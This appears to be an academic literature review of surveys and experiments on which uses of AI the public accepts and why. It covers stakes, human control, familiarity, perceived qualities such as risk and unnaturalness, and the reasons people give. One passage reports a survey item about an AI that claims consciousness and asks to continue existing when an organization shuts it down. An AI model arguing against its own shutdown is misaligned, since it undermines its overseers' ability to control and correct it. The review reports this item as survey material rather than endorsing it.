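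Parents' answers follow the stakes much less closely. While 58% definitely would not let AI decide their child's medical treatment, 69% would not let it be the child's main friend or companion. A wrong treatment can do more immediate damage than a poor friend, so these parents must object to something other than the harm a mistake could do. Perhaps they think friendship with a machine is wrong or worthless even when it goes well.

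People may also reject AI for a task because they think it does the task badly. Gallup found that Americans still rate AI below people on every task it asked about in both 2023 and 2026. The share saying that AI does worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, mostly because more people now think AI does about as well. Yet the share who think AI does more harm than good was about the same in both years. Ratings of AI's hiring recommendations did not improve, perhaps because people doubt that a machine should judge applicants at all.

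### Eleven applications in China

*Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) reports a survey on a different range of uses, most of them products rather than decisions about people. Interviewers visited a probability sample of households across China between October 2024 and February 2025 and obtained valid answers from 10,294 people. Respondents rated each application from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), or said they did not know.

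| Application | Average acceptability (1–7) | Had heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Household robots, such as robot vacuums | 5.66 | 63% |
| Smart vehicles with human assistance | 4.98 | 40% |
| Industrial robots | 4.95 | 27% |
| Smart tutors and other education products | 4.86 | 28% |
| Medical robots | 4.68 | 24% |
| Generative AI | 4.58 | 12% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 4.55 | 45% |
| Robot nannies or friends | 4.42 | 16% |
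| Humanoid robots | 4.20 | 20% |
| Virtual presenters | 4.00 | 16% |
| Virtual companions | 3.96 | 10% |

Stakes explain the top of this list better than the bottom. People liked robot vacuums, which can do little harm, the most. But they rated medical robots and self-driving cars, which can kill, above virtual presenters, which pose little danger. Virtual companions came last, much as AI friends for children did among American parents.

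Comparing the two kinds of car gives a rough test of how human control affects acceptance. People rated cars that keep a human involved 0.43 points higher than cars that drive themselves, about a quarter of the gap between the highest and lowest ratings on the list. Familiarity cannot explain the difference, because slightly more people had heard of self-driving cars.

Familiarity may explain much of the rest. Across the eleven applications, the share of people who had heard of an application correlates with its average rating at 0.81, or at 0.62 if household robots are excluded. Either people come to like what they know, or companies promote most heavily what people would have liked anyway. The ratings of the obscure applications may not mean much. About 1,200 respondents had heard of generative AI, but 8,113 rated it, so at least 6,900 people rated something they said they had never heard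 of. They were presumably reacting to the name and to the examples in the question, as Tourangeau and Rasinski's respondents did when they guessed at the Monetary Control Bill.

### Seven decisions in Switzerland, before and after ChatGPT

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked the same questions in Switzerland before and after ChatGPT's release. A survey firm questioned 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, then weighted both samples to match the population on age, gender, education, language region and politics. Respondents first read a definition of AI as software that learns from data and makes decisions or predictions, with Siri and self-driving cars as examples, and were asked to disregard films like *Terminator*.

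Respondents then considered seven decisions:

- whether a post on a social network is fake news;
- how much someone should pay for liability insurance, given their past claims;
- whether someone should get a loan, given their credit history;
- what illness a patient has, given their medical data;
- whom to interview for a job, given their CVs;
- whether to stop a patient's therapy;
- whether to release a prisoner.

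For each one they said how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide, and then chose the best way to make the decision from four levels of human control. These are the choices, averaged over the seven decisions:

| Best way to decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, but a person always checks and can step in | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A person decides, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
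| A person decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Almost nobody wanted AI to decide alone in either year, so that share had little room to fall. The share who wanted no AI at all grew by 7.5 percentage points. On the other question, the share who found an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, while the share who found it definitely acceptable fell from 13% to 10%. Average acceptance fell by more than chance would explain in either four or five of the seven decisions, as the article gives both numbers.

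The ranking of decisions by acceptance hardly changed. In both years people were most willing to let AI detect fake news and set insurance premiums, and least willing to let it choose job candidates, stop therapy or release prisoners. Only about 3% would accept AI stopping therapy without human oversight.

Other events during those 17 months could have caused the drop, because the study has no comparison group of Swiss people who hadn't heard of ChatGPT, and 96% of the second sample had. But the timing is consistent with an effect of ChatGPT. In the United States, Pew recorded its one large rise in concern, on an unrelated question, in the first half of 2023.

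The change also differed by language. The share who wanted only people to decide about stopping therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers and from 28% to 32% among German speakers. Both groups could use the same chatbot but read different newspapers, which points to news coverage rather than the technology as the cause. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the coverage differed, though they did not analyze it. Estimates for a language minority within a sample of 1,500 are also fairly imprecise.

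Learning more about AI can make people more supportive of it. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) studied a deliberative poll in Norway, a workshop whose participants answer the same questions before and after. The workshop covered AI in three public decisions: where to settle refugees, how to help people move from welfare into work, and whether to grant parole. Participants became more supportive of using AI in these decisions, and the researchers used a control group to rule out a general shift in opinion.

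The Norwegians had learned how AI would work in particular cases, whereas the Swiss had mostly learned what was in the news. That difference could explain why the two studies had opposite results, but the deliberative poll combined information with hours of discussion, so knowledge may not be the only cause.

### Why people accept AI in policing

Stakes alone do not explain which uses of AI people accepted in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll. Only 23% would be comfortable with an AI tool screening health insurance claims, while 71% would not. The split was 27% to 67% for loan applications and 30% to 64% for job applications. But 53% were comfortable with AI helping the police identify suspects, for example by facial recognition, and 42% were not. Police use had the most support even though a false match can put an innocent person in jail, which is worse than being turned down for a loan.

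Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, suggested that people may see the police use as "protecting society, not personal judgment." Protecting society can't be the whole explanation, because parole boards do that too, yet Rutgers University found that only 26% would let AI even assist with parole decisions, compared with 34% for hiring. The absence of personal judgment is a more promising explanation. Deciding whether a prisoner has changed requires judging that person, while matching a face to a photograph has a right answer that somebody can check.

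The wording also favored the police. The first three questions had AI "screen" applications, while the fourth had it "assist" officers, so only the police question clearly put a person in charge. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the result either. If everyone who would let AI make the final decision on hiring also accepted it as an assistant, acceptance of AI assistance in hiring would still be below 44% in the Rutgers survey, nine points short of Quinnipiac's figure for the police. The comparison is rough because the two surveys differ in date and method.

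An experiment can separate people's reactions to policing from their reactions to the degree of human control. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, ran a conjoint experiment on 1,008 Americans from an online panel in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents read descriptions of AI systems that varied at random in task, human control, accuracy and regulation, with 135 possible combinations. The system might drive cars, fly armed drones, perform surgery, moderate social media or carry out police surveillance. It might act alone, share control with a person or leave the person in full control. It might be right 85%, 90% or 99% of the time, and government agencies, private industry or its users might regulate it. After each description, respondents rated their support for the use and their trust in it on five-point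 scales.

Police surveillance received 0.16 points more support than self-driving cars, and no other use differed detectably from cars. Because the degree of human control varied independently, people cannot have favored police use only because they pictured an officer in charge. But 0.16 points is just 4% of the scale's range, whereas the police question in Quinnipiac's poll drew 26 percentage points more support than the loan question. The experiment did not include loans, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. Still, policing seems to have some appeal of its own, and the rest of Quinnipiac's gap seems to come from something else, such as the word "assist" or people's dislike of being screened.

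Accuracy mattered most in this experiment. Raising it from 85% to 99% added 0.39 points of support, three times the 0.13 points lost when the system was fully autonomous. Support was no lower when the person and the machine shared control than when the person had full control. The size of the accuracy effect depends on the accuracy levels the researchers chose. Going from 85% to 99% removes 14 of every 15 errors, and going from 85% to 90% added only 0.11 points. All four features together accounted for about 2% of the variation in support, which differed far more between people than between systems.

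The "trust paradox" of the title is that support exceeded trust for every use. The gap was widest for police surveillance, at 5.9% of the scale, and narrowest for social media moderation, at 4.5%. "Paradox" is a strong word for gaps this small, which also vary little between uses. People can reasonably support something without fully trusting it, such as when they want police officers on the street but also want them to wear cameras. The finding is useful mainly as a warning that a question about trust will slightly understate how many people would go along with a use.

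Kreps and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why people support AI they do not trust. They tested five beliefs, including fear of missing out, the belief that benefits outweigh risks and confidence that safeguards will come later. Support was lower when AI replaced human judgment in moderating social media, and every belief except the one about transparency appeared to account for part of the drop. However, respondents rated the beliefs in the same questionnaire as their support, so Haidt's warning about opponents of abortion applies here too.

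### Who bears the error, and who needs a hearing

People may object to AI more when the stakes are high for themselves than when they are high for others. Most adults have applied for a job or a loan, but few expect to be police suspects. When Quinnipiac asks about screening, respondents may therefore picture themselves being turned down, and when it asks about suspects, they may picture a criminal who is still at large.

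*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* reports an American study in which 987 people, a fifth of them claimants, chose whether a public servant or an AI program should decide welfare claims in 36 scenarios. The public servant always took eight weeks. The program was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. Some respondents answered for themselves, and others put themselves in the place of the other group. Both the time saved and the additional errors affected people's choices, and claimants and non-claimants had different preferences. An ordinary poll would hide this difference, because four out of five respondents would be weighing speed against accuracy in decisions about somebody else.

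People can object to AI making a decision even when they would not bear its errors themselves. Hardly any Swiss respondents will ever ask for release from prison, yet prisoner release was among the decisions they least wanted AI to make, though they may have been thinking of what a wrongly released prisoner could do to them. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025) reports a research project's surveys in Norway, which found citizens more skeptical than public administrators about using AI to resettle refugees, although the refugees would bear the errors, not either of the groups surveyed.

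Whether a case seems to need individual judgment explains some of the remaining variation in acceptance. Swiss respondents objected more to AI choosing whom to interview than to AI diagnosing an illness, although a missed diagnosis is usually much worse than a missed interview. They also accepted AI more readily for setting insurance premiums, which follow from a formula and a record of past claims. A diagnosis is right or wrong, but choosing between two CVs involves judging what the applicants are like, and people seem to want a person to make that judgment.

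Two experiments on officials' discretion fit this explanation. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports a randomized experiment with 3,245 Finnish citizens on the use of algorithms in child protection. Participants saw decisions as more legitimate when a human had discretion over the outcome. In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) used a conjoint experiment with British respondents to compare systems that combined AI with human staff. Respondents preferred more human involvement in visa decisions. For parking permits, they preferred more human involvement when officials had little discretion, but less when officials had substantial discretion.

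So people seem to welcome discretion when a family's circumstances could change the right answer, and to distrust it when every applicant should get the same answer. An official who can bend the rules on parking can do favors for friends, which a machine presumably can't. This explanation is a guess, because neither experiment asked people for their reasons, and the two were run in different countries and measured different things. If it is right, "keep a human in charge" is an incomplete summary of what the public wants.

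### How much a person in charge changes

People tend to want a human to be responsible for decisions made by AI even when the stakes are low, though less strongly than when they are high. In *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts*, Holm and Ploug (2023) surveyed 643 Danes in December 2021 about AI systems that would make decisions about them, ranging from a diagnosis to a parking ticket. For each decision, respondents rated how far they agreed that each of five safeguards was important to them, from 1 (completely agree) to 5 (completely disagree). The average rating for having a human responsible for the decision was 1.36 for a diagnosis and 1.90 for a parking ticket.

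Among the five safeguards, human responsibility varied most in importance from one decision to another. Its averages spanned 0.54 points, compared with 0.23 for performing at least as well as a person and 0.16 for evidence that the system does not discriminate. People apparently want a fair and competent system for every decision, and insist more strongly on a responsible person when the stakes are high. The survey could not show what people would give up for these safeguards, because they could agree to all five without accepting any trade-off.

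British respondents in the three studies reported in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* wanted AI to advise politicians, citizens and experts, but to have considerably less weight in public decisions than any of these groups.

Letting a person decide with AI's help would not satisfy people who object to AI in any role. For each of the five decisions in the Rutgers survey, 45% to 54% wanted no AI, and more than 90% would not let it make the final call unsupervised. About half of the people who reject an AI decision would therefore still object if a person made it with AI's help. In Switzerland in 2023, fewer people objected to any AI. Averaged over the seven decisions, 26% wanted none, and 67% chose one of the two arrangements that combine a person with AI. But that average includes lower-stakes decisions about fake news and insurance. For the decisions with the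 highest stakes, about 40% wanted no AI, which is much closer to the American figures.

These numbers also suggest that stakes still affect acceptance when a person is in charge. If about 40% of the Swiss rejected any role for AI in hiring, therapy and prisoner release, an average of roughly 15% must have rejected it for the other four decisions to give the overall figure of 26%. Rejection therefore differed by about 25 points between the two groups of decisions, even though people could choose to have AI only advise. In the Rutgers survey, acceptance differed between hiring and parole only when a person made the decision, with 34% accepting AI's help with hiring and 26% with parole. Hardly anyone would let AI make either decision alone, so there was little room for a difference.

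Human control seems to make AI more acceptable at every level of stakes, but to raise acceptance more for hiring than for parole. This interpretation is tentative because hiring and parole differ in more than stakes. To measure how much human control reduces the effect of stakes, researchers would need a large sample and would have to vary both factors at random, or at least vary both for the same kind of decision.

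*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) had the right design for testing stakes and human control together, but only 43 participants. At a self-service kiosk, each participant renewed an identity card (low stakes) and applied for social housing (high stakes). Depending on their group, they dealt with AI alone, with AI under human supervision, or with a human advised by AI. A hidden person was actually operating the kiosk. The ratings showed no significant effects of stakes or of human control. With about 14 people per group, however, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it was at least a full standard deviation, and most effects of this kind are far smaller. The result is therefore compatible with human control removing all of the effect of stakes or none of it.

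Larger experiments suggest that people care less about having a human involved when they have to weigh it against other things they value. Horvath and colleagues expected human involvement to make up for a system's faults, such as inaccuracy, high cost or the involvement of a private company, but found little evidence that it did. In the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, Oliver James, one of the researchers, says that cost and accuracy appeared to influence people more than having humans in the loop. Kreps and colleagues also found that accuracy had a larger effect than autonomy. In both experiments, people saw the systems only as lists of features, and an error rate may look more important on such a list than it would to someone waiting for a visa.

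In their second experiment, Kreps and colleagues told some respondents that AI would enhance human judgment and others that AI would replace it. Support for AI in social media moderation was about nine points lower when it replaced human judgment, but support for armed drones was higher. Kreps and colleagues suggest that some people may not know that a person still has to authorize drone strikes, or may be more open to autonomous drones than scholars assume. The drone result seems at odds with the YouGov poll, in which 57% definitely would not let AI choose military targets and fire weapons without human oversight. People may picture something milder when they read about a drone than when a question mentions choosing targets and firing.

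Using AI can also lower people's opinion of the person who stays in charge. In an experiment on 4,569 Norwegians, summarized by fAIrgov, Pascal König and Sveinung Arnesen described either a teacher who used AI to help assess students or an official who used it to divide funds among schools. Using AI made both seem less warm and less competent, and people who saw them that way found the decisions less acceptable. The effect was stronger for the teacher, who deals with students directly. Keeping teachers in charge of grading would avoid the objection to machines giving grades, but parents might still think less of a teacher who uses AI.

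Acceptance also depends on what the person in charge does. People interviewed by Aljuneidi and colleagues wanted meaningful rather than symbolic oversight. They wanted to explain their circumstances to someone before the decision and to be able to appeal it afterward. Horvath and colleagues likewise found that people accepted permit systems more readily when these included an appeals process. A caseworker who approves whatever the system recommends would not satisfy the interview participants, although most survey questions are worded so that this would count as human control.

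## Which perceived qualities of a use predict its acceptance

Stakes and human control do not explain some judgments of AI, such as American parents' strong objection to AI as their child's main friend. People's own explanations for their judgments are not always reliable. Researchers can instead ask people to rate many uses of AI on qualities such as risk and usefulness, and to judge whether each use is acceptable. They can then calculate which qualities are associated with acceptance, without relying on participants to know what influenced them.

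### A hundred applications and five tick-boxes

In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of 100 applications, half personal and half organizational. Eighty are uses of AI, such as ordering groceries or sentencing criminals, and twenty are ways of treating AI systems, such as thanking one or lying to it. The final version, *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (2026), had 589 US participants from an opt-in panel, matched to the population on sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant rated 12 applications drawn at random from one half of the list, so each application got about 70 raters.

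Participants ticked which of five qualities applied to each of 12 applications: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability. They then went through the applications again and rated how acceptable each was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The researchers had picked the five qualities from twelve candidates because they predicted acceptability best in a pilot survey of 120 people. The five qualities are therefore good predictors by design, but not necessarily what people would mention if asked.

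Here are the results for eight of the applications:

| Application | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides on launching nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 38% | 62% | 64% |
| Romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 26% | 97% | 12% |
| Robot surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 28% | 24% | 63% | 49% |
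| AI hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 68% |
| AI drives a car with nobody on board | 3.43 | 94% | 35% | 3% | 28% | 38% |
| AI evaluates employees and decides promotions | 3.64 | 41% | 47% | 27% | 32% | 64% |
| AI draws up work schedules | 5.70 | 13% | 83% | 5% | 15% | 37% |
| AI helps with office tasks | 5.88 | 15% | 76% | 8% | 8% | 34% |

People found a robot lover and a robot surgeon about equally unacceptable, but for different reasons, judging by the qualities they ticked. Nearly everyone called the surgeon risky. Fewer than half called the lover risky, but almost everyone called it unnatural. The parents who objected to AI friends for their children may have had an objection similar to the one about the lover, and making the product safer would not address it.

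### How well the five qualities predict

Eriksson and colleagues used multiple regression to find the equation that best predicts an application's average acceptability from the shares of people who ticked each quality. An equation can fit the data it was built from but predict new cases poorly, so they tested it with leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted the equation to 99 of the 100 applications, used it to predict the one left out, and repeated this for every application. They then compared the squared errors with those from guessing the overall average every time.

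The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variance in the 100 averages. Eriksson and colleagues had registered a target of 50% in advance. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. The averages have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so adding dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability reduced the typical error from about two-thirds of a point to about a third.

The researchers also fitted separate equations to the 40 personal uses and the 40 organizational ones. Each weight is the change in average acceptability if the share of people ticking that quality rose from 0% to 100%.

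| | Personal uses | Organizational uses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 3.90 | 5.92 |
| Risky | −1.04 | −1.64 |
| Beneficial | +2.72 | +1.05 (not significant) |
| Dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 |
| Unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.99 |

For personal uses, perceived benefit predicts acceptance most strongly and accountability hardly matters, perhaps because people who let AI plan their meals, for example, are accountable only to themselves. Organizational uses have a baseline acceptance about two points higher, but each bad quality lowers their acceptance more.

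Take AI deciding on nuclear launch, the least acceptable application on the list. Leaving out dishonesty for the moment, the organizational equation gives

5.92 − (1.64 × 0.94) + (1.05 × 0.08) − (2.62 × 0.62) − (0.99 × 0.64) = 2.20.

Since 38% of raters ticked "dishonest", the equation then subtracts 2.27 × 0.38 = 0.86, which lowers the prediction to 1.34. The observed average was 1.31. Nuclear launch was one of the 40 uses the equation was fitted to, so this example shows how the arithmetic works but is not a further test of the equation.

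The approach also helps explain answers that seem contradictory. People strongly objected to a company deceiving an AI about its intended use (2.44), but did not mind an organization shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing (5.24). Eriksson and colleagues argue that people are judging the human conduct rather than granting the AI rights, since 78% called the deception dishonest and 17% said the same of the shutdown. That seems right for deception, but is less clear for forcing an AI beyond its safety parameters (1.61), because 93% called that risky and may have been worried about the people nearby.

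### Whether the dislike comes first

Thirty-eight percent of people called AI nuclear launch dishonest, even though nothing in the description involves deceiving anyone. They may have disliked the idea so much that they ticked any bad quality listed. If people generally do this, the qualities they tick are just another measure of dislike, so we should expect them to predict whether people accept a use. Haidt raised the same doubt about opponents of abortion.

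Psychologists call this a halo effect, and experiments have found evidence of it for other technologies. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, by Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, proposed that people draw on their overall feeling about a hazard when they judge either its risks or its benefits. The researchers gave people information meant to change that feeling about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People told that a technology was riskier also judged it less beneficial, and those told that it was more beneficial judged it less risky. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication published in 2021, found the same pattern in two larger studies, though judgments of risk changed more readily than judgments of benefit.

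Eriksson and colleagues reply that the bad qualities mostly do not rise and fall together across applications, as they would if people ticked every bad quality for uses they disliked. Risk and dishonesty correlate at 0.04, and unnaturalness and reduced accountability at −0.01. Only 14% of people called a robot delivering a baby dishonest, though its average acceptability was 1.75. This rules out indiscriminate ticking as the main explanation, but people who dislike a use may still look for the complaint that fits it best, as Nisbett and Wilson's work would lead one to expect. They might call a robot lover "unnatural" and a robot pilot "risky", for example. The qualities would then vary independently even though people chose them after judging the use.

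People who found an application acceptable and people who found it unacceptable also largely agreed about which applications had which qualities. The researchers calculated the share of each group that ticked "risky" for each application, and the two groups' shares correlated at 0.69. The correlations were 0.66 for reduced accountability, 0.59 for dishonesty and unnaturalness, and 0.31 for benefit. People who accept a use have no dislike to justify, so their agreement with opponents suggests that the ticks partly describe the use itself. The evidence for this is weakest for benefit, even though benefit is the strongest predictor of acceptance for personal uses.

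The most demanding test averages the share of opponents and the share of supporters who say a use has a given quality, with equal weight for each group. Suppose that 90% of opponents and 30% of supporters would call any use risky. If 80% of people oppose one use and 20% oppose another, then 78% will call the first risky and 42% the second, even though neither group sees one as riskier than the other. Averaging the two groups equally gives 60% for both uses, which removes the false difference. With these adjusted ratings, the five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variance in acceptability.

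Eriksson and colleagues conclude that the true predictive power lies between 46.6% and 91.4%. The lower figure could be too low because the adjustment adds a lot of noise. With about 70 raters and an average of 1.31, at most five people can have rated AI nuclear launch above the middle of the scale, yet their answers make up half of its adjusted score. The lower figure could also be too high, because people who rate a use 1 and people who rate it 3 both count as opponents. If those who rate it 1 tick more bad qualities, the most hated uses will still get inflated scores. The 46.6% figure therefore suggests that the halo does not account for all of the predictive power, but the true value could be lower.

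Reanalyzing these data cannot show whether people reject a use because of the qualities they see in it, or see those qualities because they already dislike the use. Having one group tick the qualities and another rate acceptability would not solve the problem, because both groups would share the same dislikes. Researchers would have to change a quality and see whether acceptance changes too. Kreps and colleagues did this with an AI system's accuracy, and support rose when they raised it, so it is fairly safe to say that the risk of error affects acceptance. Unnaturalness would be harder to test, because it is not obvious how to make a robot lover more natural without changing anything else about it.

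### Predicting the average is not predicting a person

The 91.4% describes averages over about 70 people, and averaging cancels out most individual differences. Someone who knew the five shares for a new application could place it quite accurately in the public's ranking, but could not predict with much confidence whether a given person would accept it.

Eriksson and colleagues also predicted each person's rating of an application from the qualities other people ticked for it and the weight the person seemed to give each quality in their other 11 ratings. These predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.51, which accounts for about 26% of the variance. A simpler prediction, based only on how favorable the person's other ratings were, correlated at 0.30, which accounts for 9%.

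They take this as a sign that people disagree partly because they weigh the same qualities differently. That is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it, because the simpler prediction used no information about the application. Differences between applications account for 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings, so predicting ratings from each application's average alone would give a correlation of about 0.61 (the square root of 0.367). An equation with the same weights for everyone might therefore have predicted ratings at least as well as the personal weights did.

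In the study by Kreps and colleagues, four features accounted for about 2% of the variation in support. This result looks so different partly because the study predicted individual ratings rather than averages, and partly because its uses ranged only from social media moderation to armed drones and surgery. Support varies far more between uses on a list that runs from grocery orders to nuclear launch.

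### Experience with AI

People with more experience of AI found the applications more acceptable. Eriksson and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.22 between overall experience with AI and acceptance, after adjusting for which 12 applications each person was assigned. Experience accounts for about 5% of the variation in acceptance between people, so many heavy users could still object to the applications and many novices could still accept them.

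When each application was analysed separately, people with more experience of it usually found it more acceptable and beneficial, and less risky, dishonest and unnatural. On average, the five qualities statistically accounted for 44% of the link between experience and acceptance. The 2026 version describes this as a mechanism for attitude change, in which using an application improves people's view of its qualities, which makes it more acceptable.

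A one-time survey cannot show that anyone's attitude changed. People who already approve of a use are more likely to try it, which would produce the same correlations. The measure of experience also partly reflected beliefs about what is normal, because for personal uses it combined agreement with "I personally do this" and "Most people in my country do this". Hardly anyone can have had experience with robot lovers, AI judges or robot midwives. Acceptance also fell in Switzerland just as ChatGPT spread, which would be hard to explain if exposure reliably made people more accepting.

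### Why risk and benefit were enough in Germany

In a similar German study, two qualities were enough to predict acceptance. *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,100 people from an online panel who resembled the German population in age, gender, education and region. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause within ten years, such as "AI carries out medical diagnoses" or "AI destroys humanity". For each statement, they rated how likely the outcome was, how risky for themselves, how useful, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true. They answered on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to a range of −100 to +100.

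When responses to each statement were averaged across people, perceived risk and benefit explained 96.5% of the variance in how positively Germans rated the statements. Expected likelihood had no significant relationship with these ratings. One extra point of perceived benefit raised a statement's rating by 0.67 points, and one extra point of perceived risk lowered it by 0.49.

Still, Germans on average rated AI's risks (+35) higher than its benefits (−5). Only 16 of the 71 statements got a positive overall rating, and the average was −20. Benefit affects the overall rating more per point, but risk was much further from neutral, so on these weights risk accounts for about 17 of those 20 points.

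The pattern also appears in comparisons between people. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) averaged each German participant's answers across the 15 statements they had rated. It found that benefit had about twice the weight of risk, and that the two together explained 82% of the differences in overall attitude. Because the answers were averaged, this result doesn't predict what a person thinks about a particular use. Among 119 academic AI experts, recruited through the researchers' own contacts and public lists, benefit had about three times the weight of risk, and the two explained 55% of the differences.

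Taken at face value, the 96.5% figure leaves almost nothing for dishonesty, unnaturalness or accountability to add, whereas in the American study those three halved the error. Differences in measurement probably explain most of this. The Germans rated how useful something was and then whether it was positive or negative, which are nearly the same question. The Americans ticked whether a use "creates benefit to someone", which can be true of a use they detest. 45% said so of a company feeding an AI false training data to make it produce biased results, a use with an average acceptability of 1.5. The Americans then judged whether the use was acceptable, which differs from whether it would be good to have.

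The American tick-boxes also measure risk crudely, because they show how many people see a risk but not how large they think it is. The same share, 94%, ticked "risky" for a car with nobody on board and for AI nuclear launch, although a nuclear launch could do far more harm. The extra qualities may therefore have predicted acceptance well partly because they reflected differences in severity that a graded scale would have counted as risk. The German ratings, in turn, may partly reflect moral objections. AI creating "valuable works of art that are traded for money" scored −38 for usefulness, one of the lowest scores, and −11 for risk, which made it one of the uses seen as safest. Since the description says the art sells for money, people who rated this use as useless may have been objecting to something the survey gave them no way to express.

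The lists differ as well. Brauner and colleagues included outcomes such as "improves our health" and "is misused by criminals", which are not uses that people can accept or reject, and whose wording already conveys whether they are good or bad. Their list has little about deception, while Eriksson and colleagues included flattering dating profiles, faked appearance on video calls and several ways of lying to AI. A quality can help predict acceptance only if it varies across the list. The German and American results also conflict on elderly care. AI as a conversation partner in elderly care was the second most positively rated of the 71 statements in the German study, while Americans gave a robot that cares for an elderly parent, including socialization and personal hygiene, only 2.82 out of 7. This difference may be due to the inclusion of personal hygiene or to the country.

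The weights may differ between countries too. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) put the same 71 statements to 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. In the German group, benefit again had about twice the weight of risk, and the two explained 84% of the variance. In the Chinese group, they had almost equal weight (0.48 for benefit and −0.46 for risk) and explained 63%, so other considerations may matter more there. These were small convenience samples, so the difference is only suggestive, but it is a reason to refit the American equation with local data before applying it to another country.

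## The reasons people give, from lists, in their own words and in interviews

Eriksson, Brauner and their colleagues calculated which perceived qualities go with acceptance. Other researchers asked people directly why they accept or reject a use, using a list of reasons to tick, a blank box or an interview. The method affects the answers so much that a reason can rank first with one and fifth with another. On a list of possible harms from AI, 64% of Americans marked job loss as a worry, the highest share for any item. When other Americans wrote down ways in which AI is unsafe, job loss was the main point for only 9%.

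### Ticking reasons on a list

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would hand to an AI agent, a program that acts by itself to reach a user's goal. The 45 tasks came from nine areas of life, including travel, household management, work, physical health, mental health and personal finance. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area. They said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it: none, a little, a moderate amount, a lot or the entire amount.

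On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), travel tasks averaged 2.40 and communication tasks 2.37, compared with 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Everyone in the sample had used AI, 62% had a positive attitude to it, and 54% used chatbots at least daily. Any objections therefore come from a group in which most people like AI, and may differ from those of people who avoid it.

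People who wanted AI to do a lot of a task, or all of it, then saw six possible reasons: it would free up time for higher-value activities, the task is tedious, the task is stressful, the task is difficult, automation would improve their lives, or it would help them stay organized. People who wanted little or no automation saw eight reasons against it:

- a mistake would be too serious;
- they wanted more human judgment or oversight;
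- they worried about how their personal data would be used;
- they would not feel comfortable sharing the information required;
- the task needs human understanding or empathy;
- it feels too personal;
- they enjoy doing it;
- automation would bring little benefit.

Those who answered "a moderate amount" saw neither list, because Wheeler and colleagues did not want to force them into a position they had not expressed. About a quarter of all answers (25.6%) therefore came without reasons. Reasons from this group would have been the most useful, since on Zaller and Feldman's account many undecided people have considerations on both sides. People with a clear preference saw reasons for only one side. Someone might want an agent to book flights because booking is tedious and still fear that it will pick the wrong date, but the survey would record only the first reason.

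Wheeler and colleagues report how each belief was associated with wanting more automation, holding the other beliefs constant. People who trusted the agent one point more on a five-point scale wanted 0.47 points more automation. Expecting to save money had a small positive association (0.07 per point), and worrying that life would become less exciting or fulfilling had a small negative one (−0.08). The study does not report how often people ticked each reason.

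Concern about privacy had no detectable association with people's answers, although two of the eight reasons against automation are about personal information. Privacy may still matter, because people who fear for their data may trust the agent less, and the calculation would then attribute the effect to trust. Trust doesn't explain much, since trusting an agent to do a task is close to being willing to let it. The six reasons in favor included neither trust nor saving money, the beliefs that predicted people's answers, so people could give those reasons only by writing them in under "other". The reasons against left out job loss, and neither list included the belief that AI is coming whatever anyone wants.

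A larger study of paid work, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), did count the reasons. It surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Workers rated how much they wanted AI to do tasks from their own occupation, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The ratings covered 844 tasks. For 69% of ratings of 3 or more, workers gave the reason that automation would free up time for high-value work. They cited repetitive work for 47%, better quality for 47% and stress for 26%.

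The 69% is a share of ratings, not of workers who favor automation, and it includes ratings of 3, which means "moderately". Shao and colleagues therefore counted the reasons of people with lukewarm views, whom Wheeler and colleagues left out. Workers had also talked about their jobs and considered their enjoyment and job security before giving a rating. Timothy Wilson's experiments on spelling out reasons suggest that this may have changed some ratings.

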